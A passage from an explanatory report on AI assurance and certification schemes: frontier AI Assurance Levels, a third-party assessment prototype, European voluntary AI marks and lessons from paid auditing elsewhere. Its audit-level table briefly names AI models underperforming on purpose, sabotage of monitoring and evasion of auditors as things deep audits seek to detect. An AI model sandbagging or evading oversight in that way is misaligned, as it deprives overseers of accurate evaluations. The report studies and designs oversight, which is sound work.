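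Under the larger change, described in JD Supra's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience*, a company could certify its overall security as an organisation, though certification would remain voluntary for now. The certificate would give a presumption of conformity with the EU's network security directive, NIS2, and other relevant laws. It probably wouldn't help under Article 42(2), which covers certified AI systems, not the companies behind them. For it to count there, the EU would have to change the AI Act or say so in the new law.

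### Four levels for the most advanced developers

A buyer can learn little from security levels about whether an AI company has tested its models for dangerous abilities or hidden an unfavourable result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to provide this information about "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best available.

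| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited adversarial testing; interviews about responsibilities | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
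| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff across departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; looking for models that underperform on purpose; confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
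| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; accounting for computing power; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotage of the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; sites and staff at short notice | Hardware verification; several independent audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

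The main difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors look for mistakes and generally assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them, and at AAL-1 they take most of its statements at face value. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they also look for deception.

An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks of testing through the online interface, they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A government could not base a treaty on that statement, but it could base one on a report from an AAL-4 auditor that hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm the company has kept to agreed limits on retraining its models, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

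Higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, the auditor might clear a public chatbot while the company's staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. The company might loosen a filter after the test. Or the public service might be well protected while the trained model sits on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy it and run it without the safeguards. An AAL-1 audit can rule out only a few of these errors.

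Brundage and colleagues recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to aim for AAL-2 soon. They suggest, as an example, counting a company as leading if within the past year it has produced a system no more than three months behind the best of its time. They do not yet assign the two highest levels to any company.

They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain.

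In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already feasible. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 would "possibly" be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 "possibly" in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

### Which audits have reached a level

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI at the end of 2025 had no more access than ordinary users. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting the evaluators test them again. Most of this work therefore fell short of AAL-1.

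Brundage and his co-authors count a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Three of the co-authors work at METR, so this is partly an evaluator grading itself. But the group gave the review the lowest of the four grades, and they concede that some standards in other fields wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit.

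The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, so customers can reasonably ask the leading developers whether they have had an AAL-2 audit. A company that says yes should be able to show that the auditors spent months on it, saw part of the models' internals, repeated some of the company's tests and interviewed staff in several departments. Customers could ask the same questions of the six companies that must hire external auditors by 31 December under the White House accord, because they can't judge an audit's depth from the auditor's name alone.

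### A prototype for ordinary AI systems

The AALs are too expensive for the recruitment company. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach closer to the company's scale, built by a research team at Carnegie Mellon University. Part of the team's funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

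The prototype gives an outside assessor four tools: a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for everyone from executives to the people the system affects, a template for the final report, and a scoring grid that describes poor, basic, good and leading practice. The assessor uses the grid to score each subject twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. For example, the recruitment company might have a sensible plan for monitoring its software (process) but nobody might have switched the alerts on (outcome).

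Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the prototype and asked for their opinions.

An accuracy test would not have uncovered the problems at the private firm or the housing agency. Interviews at the firm showed that managers had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The developers hadn't properly consulted its intended users, and one designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never used the tool. At the housing agency, a staff member who used the system wanted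 to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

The experts generally found the prototype complete and easy to learn, but one considered it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Several worried that different assessors would reach different judgments. Some of the people interviewed about the two systems, especially those without a technical background, struggled with the questions.

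Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is thin. Members of the research team ran both trials, and they designed the grid partly from interviews about the tagging tool before applying it to the same tool. Most importantly, they collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. The trials therefore tested mainly the half of the prototype that depends on interviews rather than on evidence.

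### The weakest-link rule

The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. The assessor had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations but hasn't shown best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The assessor grades 41 subjects for both process and outcome, giving 82 grades from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading). The subjects belong to five stages: defining the problem, data, modelling, testing, and deployment with monitoring. A stage gets a 1 if lack of access prevents the assessor from grading even one of its subjects. Otherwise, it gets a 2 if any grade is lagging, a 3 if the lowest grade is "basic", and a 4 if every grade is higher than basic. The system's overall rating is the rating of its lowest stage.

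Suppose the recruitment software gets a 4 for four of the five stages but a 2 for data, because nobody checked whether the past hiring decisions in the training data were biased. The average is 3.6, which looks close to best practice, but under the weakest-link rule the overall rating is 2, so the system fails.

The rule suits this case better than averaging because excellent documentation can't make up for biased data, and a company shouldn't be able to offset a serious failure by making easy improvements at other stages.

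However, the rule gives a system rated 2 on all five stages the same overall rating as the recruitment software, so readers need the separate ratings for each stage, which the template includes. The rule also allows one mistaken grade to fail a system. If an assessor wrongly marks a sound item as lagging 1% of the time, independently for each grade, the chance of at least one such mistake among 82 grades is 1 − 0.99^82, or about 56%. A second assessor should therefore review every failing grade before it counts.

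A more serious flaw is that ratings 2 to 4 describe the system, while rating 1 describes the check. Because the lowest rating at any stage becomes the overall rating, a missing document at one stage would turn an overall 2 ("falls short") into a 1 ("not enough access"). A company that expected to fail could therefore withhold a file to get a less embarrassing result. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. It would be cleaner still to report the depth of the check and the quality of the system on separate scales.

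The access rule is demanding. In the two trials, the team collected none of the material needed to grade outcomes, so both systems would have received a 1 under a strict reading of the rule.

### Will people misread the levels?

An AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, so in principle a developer with an AAL-3 audit is not necessarily safer than one with an AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues make the same point, but they also expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. Published results will then be mostly favourable, making it easy for buyers to assume, as they probably will, that the higher level means a safer developer.

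Brundage and colleagues propose a standard report that states the scope, level, conclusion and reasoning together. This should help professional buyers, but it won't reach everyone. Investors can read exactly what a financial audit covers, yet Brundage and colleagues note that much of the public still believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. The Common Criteria gives each level a descriptive name, which is worth copying because readers are less likely to mistake "functionally tested" for a safety score than "Level 1". The abbreviation AAL could also confuse people because it already stands for levels of login security.

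### Will companies just buy the cheapest level?

Many companies will choose a shallow check, if they buy one at all. A lawyer at a large car company, interviewed by Kim and colleagues, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. A deeper check is more likely to find something wrong, so a company could pay more and end up with a worse report than a competitor that chose a shallow one.

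Supporters can reply that levels at least show which companies chose a cheaper check. Without levels, a company that bought a three-week test and one that bought a six-month investigation can both advertise "independently audited". Levels let a customer ask why a supplier stopped at the lowest one.

Grading the depth of the check works only if somebody asks companies for the deeper checks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence, and they expect insurers to offer better terms for audited models. The Cybersecurity Act takes a simpler approach: the scheme ties the level to the risk of the use and bars self-assessment above the lowest level. A minimum like this keeps companies from choosing too low a level, although they may still choose and pay their auditors.

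### What use are levels that nobody can reach?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. An AAL-4 auditor would need chips that can prove what they have run, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power. The auditor's access would also be a risk, because anyone who can examine a model closely may be able to leak or steal it. To address this risk, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects each side's secrets inside secure hardware, but so far only with small models that are not in commercial use.

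A certification level can be useful even when no system meets it. Few products could ever reach EAL7, the top level of the Common Criteria, but that isn't treated as a reason to abolish EAL2. Defining AAL-4 also shows researchers which tools are missing and stops companies from presenting an AAL-2 audit as the most thorough check possible.

The weakness of this reply is timing. Computer security could wait for better methods while most products made do with the lower levels, but AI may not be able to. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits may be necessary to verify safety agreements between the United States and China, or simply because AI becomes too dangerous to leave much doubt about a company's safeguards. If such audits become necessary before the tools are ready, no auditor will be able to give a government the assurance it needs. The government would have to rely on its own intelligence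 gathering and inspections, or refuse to let the company go ahead.

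## The case for voluntary marks and labels

Few AI companies will need an AAL-4 audit, and makers of spam filters or software that writes up meetings don't need a legal assessment either. But a hospital choosing meeting software still wants to know how often it invents things, and a small company whose product rarely does so has no official way to prove it. A voluntary mark would give that company some evidence and give its competitors a reason to do more than the law requires.

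Article 95 of the AI Act tells the AI Office and the member states to promote codes of conduct under which providers of AI systems that are not high-risk voluntarily apply some or all of the requirements for high-risk ones. Codes can also go beyond those requirements, for example on energy use, staff training and accessibility for people with disabilities. Companies or their associations may write the codes, and researchers and civil society groups can take part. But Article 95 creates no mark, names no assessor and gives no presumption of conformity, so private bodies and governments have designed their own schemes.

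VDE, a German association that writes electrical standards and tests products, makes the commercial case in *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). Start-ups with little money and few staff can show assessment results to investors or use them when bidding for contracts, and public buyers can compare bids against the same criteria. VDE sells help with these assessments, so it has an interest in the argument. Still, marks are probably most useful in procurement, because a hospital's purchasing department can read a test report and ask questions about it.

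### The schemes on offer

VDE published a grading system, VDE SPEC 90012, in 2022 and still promotes it. It also helped write the standard of MISSION KI, a German project that the federal government funded until December 2025. That standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, and assessments against it result in a pass or a fail.

Several technical inspection companies share the name TÜV but run separate schemes. The requirements in TÜV Saarland Solutions' *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), or "tested AI application", include monitoring the system in use and keeping logs for an appropriate period, but set no specific length. TÜV Austria runs TRUSTED AI through a joint venture with a software research centre and the University of Linz, and APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises it as available now. TÜV Austria describes minimum requirements that depend on risk,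 and it also describes statistical tests on independent data samples, which are better evidence than a provider's documents alone.

TÜV SÜD introduced a voluntary conformity certificate for AI products whose makers want an outside opinion before the AI Act's procedure becomes compulsory (TÜV SÜD, 2025). In November 2026 it added AI Essentials, a programme for organisations that want to use AI responsibly and securely (Hackett, 2026, *TÜV SÜD launches AI Essentials programme for responsible AI use assurance*). According to PresseBox, TÜV SÜD staff were also the first authorised lead assessors for CertifAIEd, an ethics certification from the engineers' association IEEE. They also act as trainers, so a customer should ask whether the same person did both jobs.

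BSI, the British standards body, launched three AI assurance schemes in October 2026 (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the language-model scheme as a test of how well a company's adapted model does its job. The risk management scheme examines how a company identifies and controls a product's risks. The biometric scheme instead prepares high-risk systems for the AI Act's legal procedure. BSI is accredited for that work, but a provider that needs a notified body should check that a member state has designated BSI as one.

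BSI also verifies companies' claims about performance, bias and robustness, and audits AI agents for AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

| Scheme | What it covers | Result | Assessor | Public information on criteria or uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012 | AI product | Grades A to G for each of five values | Not fixed | Full criteria |
| MISSION KI | One version of a low-risk system | Pass or fail, based on grades A to D | The provider, with an optional outside check | Criteria and an open-source tool; no use cases in the OECD's catalogue |
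| IEEE CertifAIEd | Ethical aspects of an AI product | Certificate and mark | Authorised assessors | One holder is Digicust |
| TRUSTED AI | Machine-learning system | Certificate | TÜV Austria's joint venture | White paper on the method |
| Geprüfte KI-Anwendung | AI application | Test mark | TÜV Saarland Solutions | Summary of requirements |
| BSI performance assessment | A company's claims about its AI system | Verified claims | BSI | One holder is Corsight |
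| AIUC | AI agent | Certificate | BSI, among others | BSI names safety, security, reliability and operational controls |

The evidence of uptake is thin. The software company Digicust advertises its CertifAIEd certificate, and Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that BSI tested Corsight's face recognition for bias and for performance on degraded data. A few holders can't make a mark well known, and companies won't pay for one until buyers know it and ask for it.

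Verifying claims also lets the company choose the standard it is held to. In principle, a system that reaches 98% accuracy could fail because the company claimed 99%, while one that reaches 81% passes because its company claimed only 80%. Buyers should therefore check what a company claimed as well as whether the claim was verified.

### From a criterion to a grade

VDE SPEC 90012 copies the EU energy label. VDE (2022) wanted buyers to see at a glance how closely a product matches the specification, with a separate letter grade for each subject, such as transparency, fairness or robustness.

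*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) explains how an assessor arrives at the letters. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The five values are transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value has several criteria, and each criterion has several indicators, which are questions. The observables are the possible answers, which carry grades.

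For the meeting software, one transparency criterion is the documentation of datasets, and its first indicator is whether the company has documented where its data came from. The company gets an A if it has structured datasheets that record who collected the data, how they collected it and how the company handled it afterwards. It gets a lower grade for patchier datasheets, a lower one still for general remarks about the data's origin, and a G for no documentation. If the company documented only two of the three datasets it used, it gets a G because of the undocumented one.

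The assessor then converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, and averages them to grade the criterion. Halves round towards the worse grade, so an A and a B make a B. Two kinds of indicator can override this average. A G on a "negative anchor", a necessary condition, gives the whole criterion a G. An A on a "positive anchor", a sufficient condition, gives the whole criterion an A, unless a negative anchor has already failed it. The assessor can skip some indicators that don't apply, such as those on personal data for a product that uses none.

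Suppose a criterion has four indicators, and the software gets an A on three and an F on the fourth, which is a negative anchor. The average is 5/4, or 1.25, so the criterion gets a B. If the F were a G, the whole criterion would get a G instead of a B. This rule is harsh, but it stops the company from making up for a missing necessity with good answers on other indicators.

The next step has no such protection. The assessor grades each value by averaging the grades for its criteria, with equal weights and no anchors. Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the company and its supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A company that did nothing to make its software fair, but treated its workers well and used little energy, could get a G on the first and an A on the other two. With A counted as 0 and G as 6, the average is 2, which gives the product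 a C for fairness.

That C would badly mislead a hospital worried that the software misunderstands staff with foreign accents, so the hospital should ask for the grades on each criterion. The product would have failed under the weakest-link rule in the Carnegie Mellon prototype.

The comparison with refrigerators is also imperfect, because a refrigerator's letter grade is based on its measured electricity use, while the indicator on data origin is based on documentation. A company could get an A for carefully documenting a dataset that contains almost no foreign accents.

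Hauschke and Hildebrandt's scheme has no pass mark, because the grades describe a product regardless of how risky it is, but a buyer can set a minimum, such as a B for privacy. A supplier can also have a component graded so that the company building it into a larger product needn't repeat the check. This would help the many companies that build on somebody else's model.

### A pass mark that depends on the use

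MISSION KI's standard uses the same four layers but adds a pass mark. According to the OECD's *MISSION KI*, the standard's catalogue draws on VDE SPEC 90012, the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, and the German Federal Office for Information Security's criteria for AI cloud services.

The company first describes the product and its intended use. It then works out how much protection that use needs under each criterion, normally high, moderate or low. For example, software that balances loads on an electricity grid needs little protection against discrimination, but its operators must be able to understand its decisions. Reliability matters for every product. The company then grades the product from A to D on each criterion. Each grade must meet the minimum for the level of protection needed, which is an A when the need is high.

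This avoids the averaging problem, because each criterion has to pass separately. But the company normally decides how much protection its product needs. A B for fair treatment of accents fails if the company rates that need as high, but may pass if it rates the need as moderate. An outside assessor can challenge the company's rating, but outside validation is optional. The OECD also describes the result as a plausibility check that does not quantify the remaining risk.

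The consulting service in VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) doesn't fully solve this. VDE's experts guide the customer through the standard and then document the results with them. That probably produces a better assessment than a small company could manage alone, but it is closer to coaching than to an independent check.

MISSION KI is stricter than many schemes about how long a result stays valid. A pass covers only the version the company assessed, and it lapses if the intended purpose changes, outside conditions change materially, or the company significantly modifies the system.

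### Trying the Fraunhofer catalogue on an art installation

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied one of these catalogues to a real system. The catalogue, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, works like a long questionnaire on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor gathers evidence on each criterion and uses it to argue that the system is trustworthy.

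Their system was RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam watches the viewer's face and the film changes with the viewer's emotions. In earlier work, they had found faults they couldn't fix because nobody maintained the software any more. This time they rebuilt the model from its documentation, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They had time to cover only reliability and fairness.

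| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in choosing among four emotions | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The most useful finding, in the first column, is that the original model assigned nearly equal probabilities to the four emotions, even though its top choice was right more than half the time. Exactly equal probabilities would give a confidence of 25% and an entropy of about 1.39, the maximum. The original documentation reported accuracy but not how close the probabilities were. Autischer and colleagues found this only by running tests, and they note that the Fraunhofer catalogue relies mainly on documentation.

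The catalogue also showed that nobody had recorded the gender, race or age of the people in the training images, so nobody could check the model for fairness. The team used another program to label the faces, added a third dataset and built a much larger model. The improved model was right for 69.78% of female faces and 66.22% of male faces. By race, accuracy ranged from about 62% for African-American faces to nearly 70% for Caucasian faces, a gap of 7.85 percentage points.

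For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.61%. The team could not find more training images of older people and accepted the gap because this group was not the installation's main audience. Overall accuracy had to reach 60%, and the model passed. Autischer and colleagues reasonably say that the age gap would need fixing before certification for other uses, but a 75-year-old visitor would not learn any of this from a mark on the installation. The team also calls the racial gap acceptable without stating a limit.

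Some of the improvement is hard to interpret. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, which may explain part of the difference. The team also changed the training method. The original ignored the size of the model's output scores, while the new one trains the model to produce probabilities, which could explain much of the rise in confidence. Greater confidence also isn't always better. If 78.7% is the average over all its answers, the improved model is overconfident, because it is right only 68.19% of the time.

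Despite its title, the study ends in what ISO calls a declaration, because the people who built the model also assessed it. The declaration has no legal effect. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity, and filling it in is not one of the procedures in Article 43 of the AI Act. Emotion recognition is a biometric use, so a company selling this system once the high-risk duties begin would also need a notified body to assess it while any of the harmonised standards were missing.

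The exercise was still useful preparation for those duties, which begin in December 2027. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that the professional association Isaca is urging banks to test their credit-scoring models for bias now, because retraining takes months. Testing in 2026 also gives banks time to collect any missing data.

### How people respond to labels

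Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A certification label increased survey participants' trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could relieve worries about privacy more easily than worries about how well the model worked.

Later work was less encouraging. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood those seals least.

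If that holds more widely, a familiar name such as TÜV may matter more to consumers than the criteria behind the mark. That would favour old institutions even when newer ones have better tests. More trust also helps users only if the product deserves it, so a useful label would raise trust in good products and lower it in bad ones.

An A-to-G scale could identify good products and also warn buyers about poor ones. But this works for refrigerators because the EU requires sellers to display the label whatever the grade. A software company that gets an F on a voluntary scale can leave it off its website. Buyers will then see mostly As and Bs, and won't know whether a product without a label got a low grade or its maker never applied.

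### Do many marks confuse buyers?

Voluntary AI marks and labels probably confuse buyers. "BSI" on an AI document could refer to the British standards body or to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which uses the same initials. The German BSI is developing its own framework and took comments on a draft, called A5, until the end of August, according to usd's *A5* (2026). The various TÜV companies have similar names but use different tests. An A is the highest of seven grades under VDE SPEC 90012, but it may be the minimum a product needs to pass under MISSION KI.

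The wording of a certificate can also mislead buyers. TÜV SÜD's "voluntary conformity certificate" confirms that a product meets "some or all" of the general technical requirements, but a hurried buyer could easily take it for proof that the product complies with the AI Act.

Some of the variety is justified, though. AIUC's certificate concerns an AI agent, and AI Essentials concerns an organisation that uses AI, so a single mark would hide that difference. Nobody knows yet which tests are useful, and competition between schemes lets buyers find out. The confusion would do less damage if every mark came with a standard report like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier audits.

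An international standard may help with that. The draft *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), listed in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, offers a framework and guidance for people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI. Its public enquiry ran until 3 November. The standard could make schemes easier to compare, but it probably won't make a pass in one equal to a pass in another, because that would require common thresholds as well as a common structure.

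A large buyer or a government can also choose a single scheme for a whole sector. England may do this for schools, as the Department for Education is consulting on a certification scheme for the safety of education technology and AI products. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the department will run the scheme in-house and may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. Schools would then have one mark to look for, and suppliers would have a strong reason to apply while the scheme was still voluntary.

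The department already has material it could use for the criteria. Its 2025 guidance for suppliers, *Generative AI*, sets product safety standards for AI in education, and a January 2026 update added standards on subjects including pupils' cognitive development.

How the department checks products will matter more than who owns the mark. The EDDS Institute argued in evidence to Parliament that existing certification schemes in education rely heavily on suppliers' own documents and policy statements, and do little to verify independently how products behave. This is risky. The art installation's documents looked acceptable until somebody ran the model. For a school chatbot, the department could send the kinds of message a distressed 12-year-old might write and check the replies. Testing would cost more than reading the supplier's safeguarding policy, and the department would have to repeat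 it when the supplier changed the model.

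## Does a paid certificate track real quality?

Most certifiers earn their income from the companies they assess. A company can usually choose its certifier, and it has little reason to choose one known for failing products. Sceptics conclude that assessors will be lenient. They also expect companies with weak products to be the most eager to apply, because a certificate helps most when a product would struggle to win customers without it. Defenders answer that a careless certifier can lose its accreditation, face lawsuits and ruin the reputation that makes its certificates worth buying.

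### What a pass tells a buyer

Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of the systems submitted to a certifier are sound, meaning they meet the requirements. The certifier's check passes 95% of the sound systems but also 40% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 665 sound ones and 120 unsound ones get a certificate, so about 85% of certified systems are sound. If a stricter check still passes 95% of the sound systems but only 10% of the unsound ones, the certifier issues 695 certificates, 30 of them to unsound systems, and the share of certified systems that are sound rises to about 96%.

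If a share *p* of applicants is sound, and the check passes a share *a* of sound systems and *b* of unsound ones, then by Bayes' rule the share of certified systems that are sound is *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)). *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses the same rule to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if sound products are more likely than unsound ones to end up certified.

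Whether a paid certificate tracks real quality depends on which systems are submitted as well as which pass. In the last two rows of the table, 70% of systems on the market are still sound, but providers submit only 30% of the sound ones, compared with 90% of the unsound ones.

| Who applies | Unsound applicants that pass | Certified systems that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 85% |
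| Everyone | 10% | 96% |
| Mostly makers of unsound systems | 40% | 65% |
| Mostly makers of unsound systems | 10% | 88% |

When the check is lenient and the applicants are weak, a certified system is less likely to be sound than one picked at random from the whole market. A stricter check removes most of this disadvantage.

A light check can still be worth having when mistakes do little harm. If every vendor applies, a hospital buying software to write up its meetings would cut its risk of choosing an unsound product from 30% to about 15% by choosing a certified one. A 15% risk is too high for software that decides who gets a job interview, so a higher assurance level may be worth its cost there, provided the auditor fails more unsound systems and doesn't just spend longer with the client.

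A higher level can also devalue the one below it, because companies that expect to pass the deeper check will move up and leave the lower level with weaker applicants.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on leniency comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

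Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The state already had most of the safeguards that defenders of paid assessment rely on. Audit teams needed a certification that the regulator renewed every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

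The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called back-checks.
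- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

In the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Plants polluted less in response, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

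This is strong evidence that certification and the threat of losing it aren't enough when the client chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the evidence doesn't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks.

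AI auditors probably have as much incentive to please their clients as pollution auditors do, but a second team would find their work harder to check. A second team can measure the dust from a chimney again and compare it with a legal limit. It would need the same version of the recruitment software, comparable applications and an agreed limit on the gap between men and women to repeat a fairness test. An AI auditor can also be lenient without falsifying anything, by choosing an easy set of test applications.

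### Who seeks the mark

Edelman tested the sceptics' other claim, that weak companies are the keenest to get certified, using data on about half a million popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company where Edelman sat on the advisory board. Its automated system signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to count the resulting junk mail, and installed their downloads to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for a site's traffic and type.

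TRUSTe also did little to police its members. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years.

In reply to an early version of Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal. Both this and Edelman's findings could be true, because a certifier can improve each applicant a little while attracting worse applicants than average. A 12% failure rate also doesn't show that a check is strict unless we know how many applicants deserved to fail.

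A better defence of TRUSTe is that its rules concerned privacy policies and did not limit how much email a site sent or ban spyware, so Edelman was partly measuring something the seal did not cover. Edelman answers that ordinary users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. Buyers of AI could make the same mistake by taking a security certificate as evidence of fairness.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the advantage could be due to chance, and it isn't statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. BBBOnLine also built up a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones.

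Research on ISO 9001, the quality management standard, suggests the opposite. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were far more likely to survive than similar companies that didn't, and the adopters that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

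ISO 9001 may deter companies that only want a badge, because they have to reorganise their work to pass the audit. Matching can't rule out that the adopters were already better managed. Unlike a buyer, a legislator should care whether the certificate improves companies or only identifies good ones, because it could no longer identify them if the law required every company to hold it.

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same template as ISO 9001, so its certificates may also be a sign of well-run companies. But a company can survive and grow while its software treats people unfairly. Of the outcomes Levine and Toffel measured, injuries are the closest to the harms that AI rules are meant to prevent, and certified companies did only slightly better on them.

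### The breast implant case

From 2001 to 2010, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold hundreds of thousands of breast implants worldwide that were filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it should have used. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had approved PIP's quality system as its notified body. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, but never inspected its business records or had the implants examined.

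A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the wrong silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2017. According to *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017), the court held that responsibility lies first with the manufacturer but can extend to the notified body. A notified body has no general duty to monitor, but if there are signs that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations.

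Liability therefore offers some protection, but less than defenders suggest. It comes after the harm, and an assessor that examines only documents may never see a warning sign. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced.

The case is a warning about fraud more than about leniency. This kind of fraud could be easier in AI, because a developer can replace the approved model with a cheaper one without buying physical materials such as silicone. But an assessor with enough access can also detect the switch more easily, by comparing the digital fingerprints of the approved model and the one in use.

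### New York's hiring audits

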